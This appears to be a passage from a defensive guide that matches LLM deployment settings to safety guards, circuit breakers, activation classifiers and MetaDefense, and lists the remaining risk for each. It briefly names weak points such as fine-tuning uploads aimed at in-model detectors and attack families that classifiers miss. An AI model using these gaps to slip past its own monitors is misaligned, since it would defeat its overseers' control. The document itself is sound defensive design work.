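| Closed API | A separate guard on requests and answers | The builder can't retrain the model or read its activations | Harmful answers that remain with the guard on, and false refusals on the service's own traffic |
| Own weights, no customer fine-tuning | Safety training or circuit breakers, with an activation classifier that sends suspicious cases to a guard | Most traffic needs only the low-compute check | Attack families missing from the classifier's training data, repeated after every model change |
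| Customer fine-tuning | A separate guard trained on the provider's harmful examples, plus safety training meant to withstand fine-tuning | The customer's training job can't change the guard | Harmful uploads, including some aimed at any detector inside the model |
| Tight memory | Circuit breakers or MetaDefense if the builder controls the weights, otherwise a guard with under 1 billion parameters | These add little or no weight memory | False refusals on requests that look harmful, because small detectors can cause many |
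| High-severity harm | A separate guard that reads the request and answer together, plus a detector inside the model if possible, with either able to block | One missed answer can do more damage than many false refusals | Attackers who adapt to the complete system, with results for each kind of attack |

When more than one row applies, the builder should first rule out defences that the attacker could change or that the builder can't install. For example, a provider that is short of memory and lets customers fine-tune its model shouldn't rely on MetaDefense alone until it has tested it against uploads aimed at the label. The provider could share one guard among all its customers, or try running the checks with the customer's added weights switched off.

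The recommendation for a closed API is the firmest, because the builder has few alternatives. The one for tight memory is the least certain, because the evidence for MetaDefense comes from its own developers' tests on small models, and the independent test of circuit breakers covers two older models. A builder who can fit even a small guard in memory should compare it with the single-model defences before deciding against it.
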